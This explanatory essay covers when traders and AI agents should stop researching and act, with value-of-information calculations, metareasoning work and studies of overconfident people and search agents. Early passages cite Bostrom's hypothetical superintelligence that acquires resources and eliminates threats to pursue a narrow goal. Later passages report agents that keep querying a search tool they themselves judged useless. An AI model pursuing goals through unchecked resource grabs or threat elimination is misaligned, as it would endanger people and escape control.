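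Even correcting inconsistent beliefs can be a waste of effort. Suppose a trader thinks a share is 60% likely to rise and 50% likely to fall, though only one can happen. A bookmaker could charge her $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the share rises and $50 for one that pays $100 if it falls. She would pay $110 and get back at most $100. But Bostrom points out that an agent who doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker has little to lose by leaving its beliefs as they are. A trading program has more reason to correct its beliefs, since other traders look for mistakes like this.

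A system that seeks knowledge for its own sake is different, and being intelligent wouldn't prevent it from having that goal. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It has no reason to stop calculating, even if the digits are useless for anything else. But Bostrom argues that it would also have reason to acquire resources and eliminate threats, since both would help it calculate more digits. It might trade shares, for example, to pay for computers.

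A system's goal might also include both profit and knowledge. Suppose reports cost $4 each, and a trading program's goal counts each report it reads as worth $1 in itself. The program will act as if reports cost $3, so it will wait until one side leads by three reports instead of two. Its average trading profit falls from $23.08 to $21.71. If the goal counts each report as worth more than $4, the program has no reason to bet before it has read every report, and if the supply never runs out, it may never bet. A designer could give a program such a goal by accident, for example by rewarding it for every accurate forecast as well as for profit.

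### When the stakes are very large

Some facts are valuable only in combination, so the value of research doesn't always fall steadily. Even when it does, the value of another report can be small compared with the stakes but large compared with the report's price. The table shows the best rule for larger bets when reports still cost $4.

| Amount won or lost | Best lead to wait for | Average number of reports | Average spending on reports |
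|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 3.85 | $15 |
| $1 million | 26 | 130 | $520 |
| $1 billion | 43 | 215 | $860 |

At high stakes, betting ten times as much justifies only about 28 more reports on average, because the chance of a mistake falls by about a third each time one side's lead grows by one report. A trader with $1 billion at stake should do much more research than one with $100 at stake, but she should still spend less than $1,000 on research, on average, before stopping.

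If a trader spends time rather than money on research, larger stakes may not justify more of it. When waiting for each report shrinks the stakes by 15%, she should stop at a lead of two whether she is betting $100 or $1 billion. A larger bet increases both the benefit of another report and the loss from delay.

Bostrom describes an agent with almost unlimited goals that might have the chance to become the first superintelligence, and so to shape the future of life on Earth and beyond. He concludes that it would place a very high value on improving its own intelligence. But it might not be able to take its time because, as Bostrom also notes, an agent that starts late may find that its competitors already hold the resources it wanted.

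### An agent with nothing better to do

Diminishing returns alone will not make an agent stop gathering information if it has nothing better to do. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected value. It will also keep acquiring resources for more checks.

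Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance it has made a mistake. Each check has a 50% chance of finding a mistake if there is one, and the agent can then correct it. The first check adds half a percentage point to its chance of success, the second adds a quarter of a point, and the third adds an eighth. If each check also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the paperclips, the agent should stop after six checks. If checking has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop.

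This agent made its paperclips before it started checking, but a trader might never act if she has an unlimited supply of free reports and loses nothing by waiting. Whatever lead she decides to bet at, waiting for a larger one is worth more, so no stopping rule is best. But if she always waits for a larger lead, she never bets and makes nothing.

Even a tiny cost solves this problem. If each report costs one cent, she should bet once one side leads by 18 reports, which takes about 90 on average.

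A program that wants as much profit as possible nearly always gives up some profit by continuing its research, since it could use the time for another trade. A program with a limited target might not. If its owner asks it only to make $100, it could make the money and then keep checking its account balance forever.

### Research and trading at the same time

A system with several computers can research and trade at the same time. Suppose it has ten machines and bets on the same share every week, and the share's direction one week doesn't help predict its direction the next. Each week, each machine can either read one report about next week's direction or use all the reports the system read the week before to place a $100 bet on this week's direction.

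With one machine reading, the other nine make an average of 9 × $20 = $180 a week. With three reading, the other seven make 7 × $29.60 = $207.20. With five reading, the other five make $182.56. The system should therefore use three machines for research and seven for trading every week.

This system never switches from research to action, because after the first week it does both. The diminishing value of reports determines how many machines it uses for research, not when it starts trading.

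Sometimes a single step is both research and action. When the trader tried out a new method, for example, the trades also provided information. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers, notes that an agent may have to interact with its environment to observe something, and that a single tool can both return information and carry out actions.

Even a system that judges well when to stop researching won't trade if it can only give advice. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that users will generally prefer AI systems that act on their own to ones that only advise, because users want profit more than excellent advice about which stock to buy. Human approval also takes time. If it takes half the time of each trading decision, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed. The essay acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare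 disasters may slow the shift to systems that act.

### What a step of thinking is worth

A system also needs time to judge whether more research is worthwhile. In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. An agent with type I rationality always takes the act with the highest expected utility, as if thinking took no time or resources. Russell and Subramanian quote Good's definition of type II rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

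The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a method for controlling a program's reasoning. They treated each step of thinking as a choice, like the trader's choice of whether to buy another report. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the program's decision if it does the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the expected loss from doing all this thinking. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) compares this with Howard's value of information. The main difference is that the information comes from thinking instead of from the outside world.

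Finding the best sequence of computations is usually too difficult, so Russell and Wefald had their program compare single computations and evaluate each one as if the program would have to act immediately afterwards. They called this the single-step assumption, and it amounts to applying the one-step rule to thinking.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption is wrong in general but can still work well. Their Othello program, which used a formula based on the assumption, soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method. Their program examined significantly fewer positions, and both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions.

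Suppose a trading program can buy one of three shares. Share A is equally likely to gain or lose $150. Share B is equally likely to gain $25 or $175. The program already knows what share C will gain. It can spend $20 of computing time to find out exactly what A will do, and another $20 to do the same for B.

If C will gain nothing, the program's best choice without further thought is B, which has an expected gain of $100. Analysing A has a 50% chance of revealing a gain of $150, which is $50 better. This is worth $25 on average, or $5 after the cost of the analysis. Starting with B is worth $1.25 after all costs, because the program could go on to analyse A if it found that B would gain only $25. That finding alone would not change its choice, since it would still prefer B to C.

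The table shows what each analysis is worth compared with acting immediately. "One step" means the program must act after that analysis, and "full" means it can continue in the best way.

| Known gain from C | Analyse A: one step | Analyse A: full | Analyse B: one step | Analyse B: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 | −$20.00 | +$1.25 |
| $100 | +$5.00 | +$13.75 | +$17.50 | +$20.00 |
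| $200 | −$20.00 | −$20.00 | −$20.00 | −$20.00 |

The program should analyze A first if C will gain nothing, analyze B first if C will gain $100, and buy C immediately if C will gain $200. The program has nothing to learn about C, but C's gain affects which analysis it should do first. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) uses these numbers on a different scale to show that no score that depends on one option alone, such as the Gittins index, can always identify the best computation.

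### Where the one-step rule fails

The one-step figures lead to the right first choice in all three rows of the table. They fail when a program needs several computations to change its choice, just as the trader needed both her second and third reports to change her mind. Hay and colleagues tested the one-step rule in simulations where a program had to choose among 25 options with unknown success rates. The program soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice, so it stopped. Lowering the penalty for each computation then did little to improve its results.

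The method that did best in this test was the "blinkered policy" of Hay and colleagues. A program following it considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time, which is much easier than considering every possible sequence of computations. The policy relies on each computation giving information about only one option, so it wouldn't suit a trader whose reports give information about the value of every bet.

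Hay and colleagues also modified a program that plays Go. It chose moves by simulating how the game might continue, and it stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, which left more simulations for later moves. On a small board, it won up to 64% of its games against a version that used the popular UCT method. The modified program also used a different method to choose which moves to simulate, so better stopping may account for only part of its success.

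UCT is based on methods for the bandit problem. These methods have no stopping rule because every trial in a bandit problem is a real action. A programmer who uses such a method to control thinking has to add a separate limit, such as a maximum number of simulations. A program can therefore be good at choosing what to think about without a way to decide when to stop.

### Deciding how long to decide

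Thinking takes time and effort, and so does deciding how much to think. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick an amount immediately, or she could first choose a method for working it out. She could also spend time comparing methods, and before that, deciding how to compare them. This seems to go on forever, since each level appears to improve on the previous one for the same reason.

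*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states the problem in symbols. An ideal agent chooses the policy π with the highest utility U(π). If comparing policies is too costly, the agent might instead maximise

U(π) − C(π)

where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But this is another maximisation problem, and solving it has a cost of its own.

The trader faces the same difficulty. When reports cost $4, she earns $7.08 more with the best rule than with the one-step rule, but she has to solve the Bellman equation to find the best rule. She shouldn't solve it if doing so costs more than $7.08, but she doesn't know that figure until she has solved it.

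Thorstad discusses several replies. Barton Lipman and others showed that, in some models, the endless series of problems approaches a limit, and proposed that an agent should do whatever is best in the limit. Philippe Mongin looked for cases where every level above a certain point leads to the same act. These solutions may describe problems very unlike those that agents with limited abilities face. Jon Elster proposed that the agent stop deliberating at some level and accept a result that is good enough. Thorstad objects that deciding what is good enough is another problem the agent would have to deliberate about.

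Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. A bet is rational if no other bet has a higher expected result, while a way of choosing bets is rational if no other way does better after subtracting the cost of thinking. A trader who bets after one report does $7.08 worse than she would with the best plan. But if finding that plan would have cost her $10, she was right to use the simpler rule. Thorstad adds that people may face only the first few levels, because they can't make real choices at the higher ones. At some levels, the best decision may be not to deliberate.

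Russell and Subramanian argue that full type II rationality is seldom useful, because choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. They suggest evaluating a whole program instead of each decision it makes, and they call an agent bounded optimal if its program does as well as any program could on that machine, in the environments it faces. Such a program may be hard to find, but Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that it must exist, because a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs.

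A designer can do difficult calculations in advance and spread their cost over many decisions. Suppose solving the trader's Bellman equation costs $500. This is far too much for a single bet, but the solution is a simple rule: bet when one side leads by two reports. A program can apply this rule at almost no cost, so the calculation pays for itself after 71 bets.

A fixed rule can also become outdated. Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) discusses this problem for agents that make plans. An agent that keeps reconsidering its plan loses much of the benefit of having one, but if it never reconsiders, it may keep following the plan after circumstances have changed. Icard reports that in simple artificial environments, even very simple rules for when to reconsider can be optimal.

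Designers also have to decide how long to spend looking for a better program, so the regress returns at their level. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can prove a stopping rule is best once they count every cost of finding it. But the regress doesn't show that the system will never stop, because a program that bets when one side leads by two reports will do so whether or not anyone has proved that its rule is best.

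### The conclusion that survives

Hay and colleagues proved a theorem that supports a more limited version of the argument. Suppose each report or computation costs c, and the system uses the best stopping rule. If its research cost more on average than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the most that research can be worth, the system would do better to act immediately. So

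average number of reports or computations ≤ EVPI ÷ c

Because this average is finite, the system stops with probability one. For the trader, the limit is $100/$4 = 25 reports, although the best rule averages only 3.85. The limit is much looser when the stakes are very large. With $1 billion at stake, it is 250 million reports, while the best rule averages 215.

Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal policy has zero probability of computing forever, although their introduction says that it could. Their example shows that the number of computations may have no fixed maximum. The trader's reports could keep cancelling out for any length of time, though the chance that she will need more than 100 reports is less than one in a quadrillion.

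In other problems there is a maximum. Suppose the trader will place one $100 bet, using either her familiar method, which wins 60% of the time, or a new method about which she knows nothing. She can test the new method on past data for $4 a test. Hay and colleagues proved that if the familiar method wins with probability λ, the best plan never needs more than

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

tests. Here c is the cost of a test as a fraction of the difference between winning and losing. For the trader this is $4/$200 = 0.02, so she should never run more than nine tests. A fixed maximum exists because each new result can shift her estimate by less and less.

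The limit on average spending doesn't require diminishing returns. It also doesn't require the system to find the best stopping point, as long as its rule does at least as well on average as acting immediately. If we include the cost of deliberation, the system's average total spending on reports, calculations, and decisions about what to calculate can't exceed the EVPI.

The limit depends on each step having some minimum cost. If the first report costs $4 and each later one costs half as much as the one before, the trader can buy as many as she likes for less than $8 in total. She could then always do slightly better by waiting for a larger lead, just as she could when reports were free.

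The strongest remaining conclusion therefore concerns a system that wants only profit and can gain only a limited amount from research. Such a system will, with probability one, eventually stop researching any given question if every further step of research or thought costs at least some minimum amount and its stopping rule does no worse on average than acting immediately. It will then trade if it can and if a trade looks better than staying out. It may stop too early or too late, and it may start researching again when its knowledge goes out of date.

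## How well people and AI agents judge when to stop

Most people read until they feel sure enough or run out of time, rather than calculating a stopping rule before they start. Feeling sure is a poor guide, because extra information often makes people more confident without making them more accurate. AI agents can err differently, by continuing to use a source they have already judged useless.

### More facts, more confidence

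In a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers. He gave each of them a list of 88 facts about horses' past performances and asked which five they would most want, then which 10, 20 and 40. Using data from real races, they predicted the first five finishers with five facts about each horse, then with 10, 20 and 40. *Additional information*, a chapter on decision making, gives figures for how often they picked the winner.

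| Facts about each horse | Winners they picked | Winners they expected to pick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | Over 30% |

Each race had ten horses, so a random guess would have been right 10% of the time. With five facts, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time and put their chances at 19%. With 40 facts, they were no more accurate but put their chances at more than 30%. At that level of confidence, a handicapper would pay more than $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if their horse wins, though the ticket is worth only $17 on average.

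We should expect the later facts to add little, because the handicappers had chosen the most useful ones first. Accuracy stayed flat on average, but three of the eight handicappers became less accurate with more facts, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same. With so few people, some of these differences could be chance. When Slovic had them judge races a second time, their rankings often changed, and they changed more when the handicappers had more facts. This inconsistency conflicts with the assumption in Good's theorem that an agent uses information perfectly.

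Stuart Oskamp had found a similar pattern in a 1965 experiment, which Plous describes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates read a case study of a 29-year-old man in four parts. After each part, they answered the same five-option multiple-choice questions about him and estimated how likely they were to be right. From the first part to the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to about 28%, while their confidence rose from 33% to about 53%. The three groups did not differ significantly.

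Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie got a similar result in 2008 with college football experts who predicted games, according to The Health Care Blog's *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). In a 2007 experiment on basketball, people's predictions got worse when they learned the teams' names as well as their statistics.

### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

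This can happen when new facts repeat old ones and the reader doesn't notice. Suppose reports cost the trader $1 each, and every report after the first is a reprint of it, but she thinks they are all independent. If they were, her best rule at that price would be to read until one side leads by six reports. The reprints all agree, so her confidence rises from 60% to 69%, 77%, 84%, 88% and 92%, and then she bets. She is still right only 60% of the time, and she has spent $6 on a bet worth $20 when the first report alone would have cost $1.

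The mistake is much more expensive if she can choose her stake. A reinvesting trader who is 92% sure should stake 84% of her wealth. If she is right only 60% of the time, her wealth will halve about every two bets in the long run.

False confidence also makes her undervalue good evidence. Because she is 92% confident, she thinks learning the truth before betting would be worth only $16, when it would be worth $80.

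Rising confidence is therefore a sign of progress only if accuracy is rising too, which she can check only by comparing her predictions with what happened. Plous reports that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. One researcher found that overconfidence increased with the incentive to perform well, so paying people to do well is not a substitute for this feedback.

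Overconfidence also tends to be greatest when accuracy is close to chance, as it often is for share prices. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people market reports on 12 stocks and asked whether each would rise or fall. The participants were right 47% of the time but, on average, 65% confident. Someone with that accuracy and confidence who made the trader's usual $100 bet would expect to gain $30 on average but would lose $6.

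None of this means that people should generally read less. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports three studies of people who estimated or predicted uncertain quantities. Those who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views collected more information, and people who collected more did better. They may also have been more careful in other ways, so the extra information might not explain the whole difference. These results are compatible with Slovic's if the information in the three studies was more useful than the handicappers' last 35 facts. *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence in 1999, makes a similarly limited point about intelligence analysts. It questions the assumption that a lack of information is the main obstacle to their accuracy.

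### Trading on too little

Most private investors do very little research. In *The Research Behavior of Individual Investors* (2025), Laarits and Wurgler used browser records to measure how long investors spent reading about the shares they traded. The median investor spent about six minutes per trade, mostly just before trading, and the average was about half an hour. Investors spent more of this time on price charts than on anything else. According to The Irish Times' *Most investors research stocks like they choose a sandwich* (2025), the median investor spent about six seconds on risk statistics.

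Six minutes of research may be enough. If the price already reflects everything an investor could learn in an hour, she would waste the other 54 minutes, and her mistake may be trading at all rather than researching too little.

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) measured what trading cost 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. After costs, the households that traded most earned 11.4% a year and those that traded least earned 18.5%, while the market returned 17.9%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $19,100 for the first group and $27,700 for the second.

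Before costs, the two groups earned almost the same, so the frequent traders did not choose especially bad shares. Their trades didn't bring in enough to cover the trading costs. Buying and later selling a holding cost about 4% of its value on average, with 3% going to commissions and 1% to the gap between buying and selling prices. The most active households replaced their whole portfolio more than two and a half times a year.

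Barber and Odean conclude that these investors were overconfident. If they had judged their chances correctly and traded only when the expected gain covered the cost, trading more should not have left them so far behind. Investors also trade because they need cash or want to adjust their risk or reduce their taxes, but Barber and Odean argue that these reasons can't account for so much trading. They did not measure the investors' confidence or how much the investors had read, so this evidence of overconfidence is indirect. Some households may have traded because they enjoyed it. Many brokers have cut commissions since the 1990s, so the same habits would probably cost less today.

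The same overconfidence can lead someone to read too much and trade too readily. Suppose the trader with the reprints pays a $25 fee for each bet. Before she starts, she expects to make $33.70 after all her costs. She reads six reports and bets, and on average she loses $11, so she would have done better to read nothing and not bet.

### Agents that know a search is failing

AI agents built on language models face the same decision whenever they use a search tool. After each search, the agent either searches again or gives its answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested seven such agents with a search tool that sometimes failed, returning paragraphs about something unrelated. In some tests the tool never worked. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, so an agent that gave up immediately would also have done badly. Each agent could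 take up to eight actions, including its final answer.

The researchers asked the agents what they thought of the results in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question couldn't influence the search. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right, because it often knew the answer from memory.

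Continuing to search can be rational if an agent thinks there is no penalty for it. The basic instructions left out the limit of eight actions and the rule that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so Zhang and colleagues tried giving the agents more information.

When the researchers stated the action limit, the three smallest models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the limit was doubled, these models made about twice as many searches on a failing tool and were no more successful. The extra searches could still be sensible if they are free and the tool might recover, so a better test is one where searches have a cost. When each search cost 0.05 and a correct answer earned 1, two more searches were worth making only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by at least ten percentage points. The three models still waited until the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered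 nearly every question at that price, but it took little account of whether its searches had been useful.

Telling agents that they could answer from memory made one model, Qwen3-8B, answer too early. On questions where the tool started working after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Adding a stopping rule to the instructions partly worked for some models and did not work at all for others. Showing agents a running count of their useless results did not make them use that count to decide when to stop.

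The agents reliably stopped in response to the evidence only when the program running them enforced a rule. After five useless results in a row, the program removed every option except answering. This raised every model's success rate with a failing tool. Across all the patterns of failure, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%. But for two of the four open models in the main comparison, stating the limit raised the success rate more than the rule did. Most of the models were also small, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the stronger ones, sometimes stopped in response to the evidence without any prompting.

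### Agents that misjudge their chances

An agent can also fail because its estimates are wrong. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, studied an agent that can answer a question from memory or search first. A correct answer is worth less after a search. If γ is the fraction of the reward that is left, the agent should search when

γ × (chance of being right after searching) ≥ chance of being right now

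Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being right from memory and an 80% chance after searching. If searching reduces the reward by 15%, it should search, because 0.85 × 80% is 68%, which is more than 60%. If searching reduces the reward by 30%, it should answer immediately, because 0.7 × 80% is 56%.

Even the small model Qwen3-8B could follow the best policy in a puzzle where one of several boxes held a prize, when Ding and colleagues gave it the probabilities. The main difficulty was that language models are often bad at estimating their own chances of being right. On a set of factual questions, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues reduced the gap to 3 points by using the model's past results to correct its confidence. Agents with the corrected estimates made better choices about when to search. Training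 an agent with rewards alone did not teach it to adapt in the same way.

Zhang's agents judged their evidence well but did not act on those judgments, while Ding's agents needed better estimates. More accurate estimates won't help an agent that ignores them, so a designer needs to know which problem an agent has.

An agent may also keep thinking after it has settled on a choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped a model at many points in its reasoning to see what it would do if it had to act then. The average probability it gave to the action it finally took rose from 35% in the first tenth of its reasoning to 92% by the last quarter. Its preference almost always settled before it stated a choice, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

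The model may still have needed the rest of its reasoning. A preference counts as settled only if it never changes again, so nobody can identify that point until the reasoning is over. Thinking that confirmed the choice may also have been useful. When the trader's first two reports disagree, a third is worth $20 to her, even though half the time it leaves her original bet unchanged.

### Training an agent to stop

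Designers can train an agent to judge better when to stop. In *CaRT* (2025), the model chooses at every step whether to stop, such as whether to ask a patient another question or give a diagnosis. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on simulated jobs in which it had to collect information and then act on it.

The researchers started with mathematical problems that a computer could solve exactly. A language model turned each problem into a simulated job, such as managing a warehouse, and hid some of the numbers, which the agent had to use tools to find. Knowing the solutions let the researchers score the agent automatically. A score of 0 meant it did no better than a simple default plan, and 1 meant it matched the best result possible with full information. They trained the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 of these jobs. The model attempted each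 job several times, and the training method, GRPO, made the choices in its better attempts more likely and those in its worse attempts less likely.

In one test, an AI agent could inspect up to 14 options, paying a separate fee for each, and then choose one. The table compares the agent before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Options inspected | 14 | 8 |
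| Value of the chosen option | 93.29 | 93.29 |
| Inspection fees | 134 | 27 |
| Net result | −40.71 | 66.29 |

After two cheap inspections, the untrained agent had found the option it would eventually choose. It decided to look at "a few more to ensure I'm not missing a better option" and ended up inspecting every option. The trained agent reasoned that further inspections would only lower its result unless it found something far better than 93.29, which it thought unlikely. Each of the six options it skipped would have cost nearly 18 to inspect.

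In another test, training led the agent to search more rather than less. The agent had to stock a shelf over seven periods and could look up how profitable each of eight items would be. The untrained agent looked up four items, started buying, and later couldn't afford an item that had become very valuable. It scored 0. The trained agent looked up all eight before making a plan, and scored 1.

Shen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often each mistake happens. The average scores are more mixed.

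| Type of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planning tasks (average of five types) | 0.204 | 0.815 |
| Opening options one at a time, with no going back | 0.350 | 0.767 |
| Paying to inspect options, then choosing one | 0.310 | 0.376 |

The 14-option test belongs to the last type, where the average barely improved. The agent had not trained on either of the last two types. For both, a score of 1 means matching someone who knew the answers in advance, so no real agent could expect to reach it.

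Better stopping probably explains only a small part of the improvement in planning. When Shen and colleagues gave the untrained agent all the hidden numbers at the start, its average score was only 0.231. When they gave it the same problems in writing and asked for a complete solution, it scored 0.962, so it could solve the problems but did badly when it had to carry out a plan step by step. The results come from a single training run, and another run might give somewhat different scores.

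### Checks that don't need a full calculation

For most everyday decisions, working out an exact stopping rule would take more effort than it saves. It will often be enough to spend a few minutes asking what you are deciding, what relevant facts you don't know, whether knowing them would change your decision, and whether finding them out is possible and worth the time and money.

It helps to name a specific finding that would change the decision. The trained agent did this when it considered how good another option would have to be. The untrained agent's only aim was to avoid missing anything, which is a reason to inspect every option. Changing the decision may take several facts together. When the trader is 80% sure of a rise, for example, it takes four reports of a fall to change her bet.

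The next step is to estimate how likely that finding is, how much it would help, and what it would cost to look. The trader's second and third reports together offer a 24% chance of gaining $40, which is worth $9.60 on average, more than the $8 they cost at $4 each. A rough estimate is often enough. If an inspection costs 18 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding something better than 93.29, the better option would have to be worth more than about 270 on average to justify looking.

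This check is only as reliable as its probabilities, which both people and language models often get wrong. Ding's correction suggests using past results instead of the feeling of confidence. An investor who has been right 47% of the time when she felt 65% sure should use 47%.

Setting a budget in advance prevents an endless search. The budget should not exceed the expected value of perfect information, and it can often be much lower. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, suggests estimating the cost of a search before it starts by dividing the bits needed by the bits one step provides, then multiplying by the cost of a step. The trader needs 1 bit to be certain of the share's direction, and her first report provides 0.0290 bits. At $4 a report, certainty would cost her at least $138 by this estimate, more than the $100 it is worth.

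But she shouldn't give up, because she can make $23.08 on average by betting before she is certain. Lutati's estimate is more useful when a partial answer is worth nothing. The evidence for it is also limited. In one test, programs had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour, and the estimate never exceeded the number of steps they took. But on average it equalled the number of points in the graph, and no program could finish in fewer steps than that.

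A budget can also do harm if it becomes a target, as it did for the small models that waited until their last action. The table shows how the trader does under different simple rules when each report costs $4.

| When she stops | Average number of reports | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| At the first later report that leaves her bet unchanged | 2 | $12.00 |
| After two reports in a row leave her bet unchanged | 3.63 | $18.11 |
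| When one side leads by two | 3.85 | $23.08 |
| When one side leads by two, or after nine reports | 3.70 | $22.70 |
| After nine reports, whatever they say | 9 | $10.69 |

A limit of nine reports costs her only 38 cents on average if she still stops when the evidence is clear, but she loses more than half her profit if she always reads all nine.

Another common piece of advice is to record whether recent findings have changed anything, and the first two rules in the table test it. A single report that changes nothing is a bad reason to stop, because the second report never changes her bet. Waiting for two in a row works better, but it doesn't account for the strength of the evidence, since she would stop after three reports whether all three agreed or only two did.

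A finding can also change a decision without improving it. Slovic's handicappers sometimes picked a different winner when they looked at the same data again. So the record should include the predictions made before and after each batch of research, and later the actual result. After enough decisions, it will show whether the extra research made the predictions more accurate.

Keeping a record may not be enough to make someone stop. Zhang's agents did not use the count of useless results to decide when to stop, even when they could see it, and only an enforced rule worked reliably. A trader could similarly ask a colleague to end her research once it meets a condition they agreed on beforehand. Zhang and colleagues tested only AI agents, so we don't know how well this would work for people.
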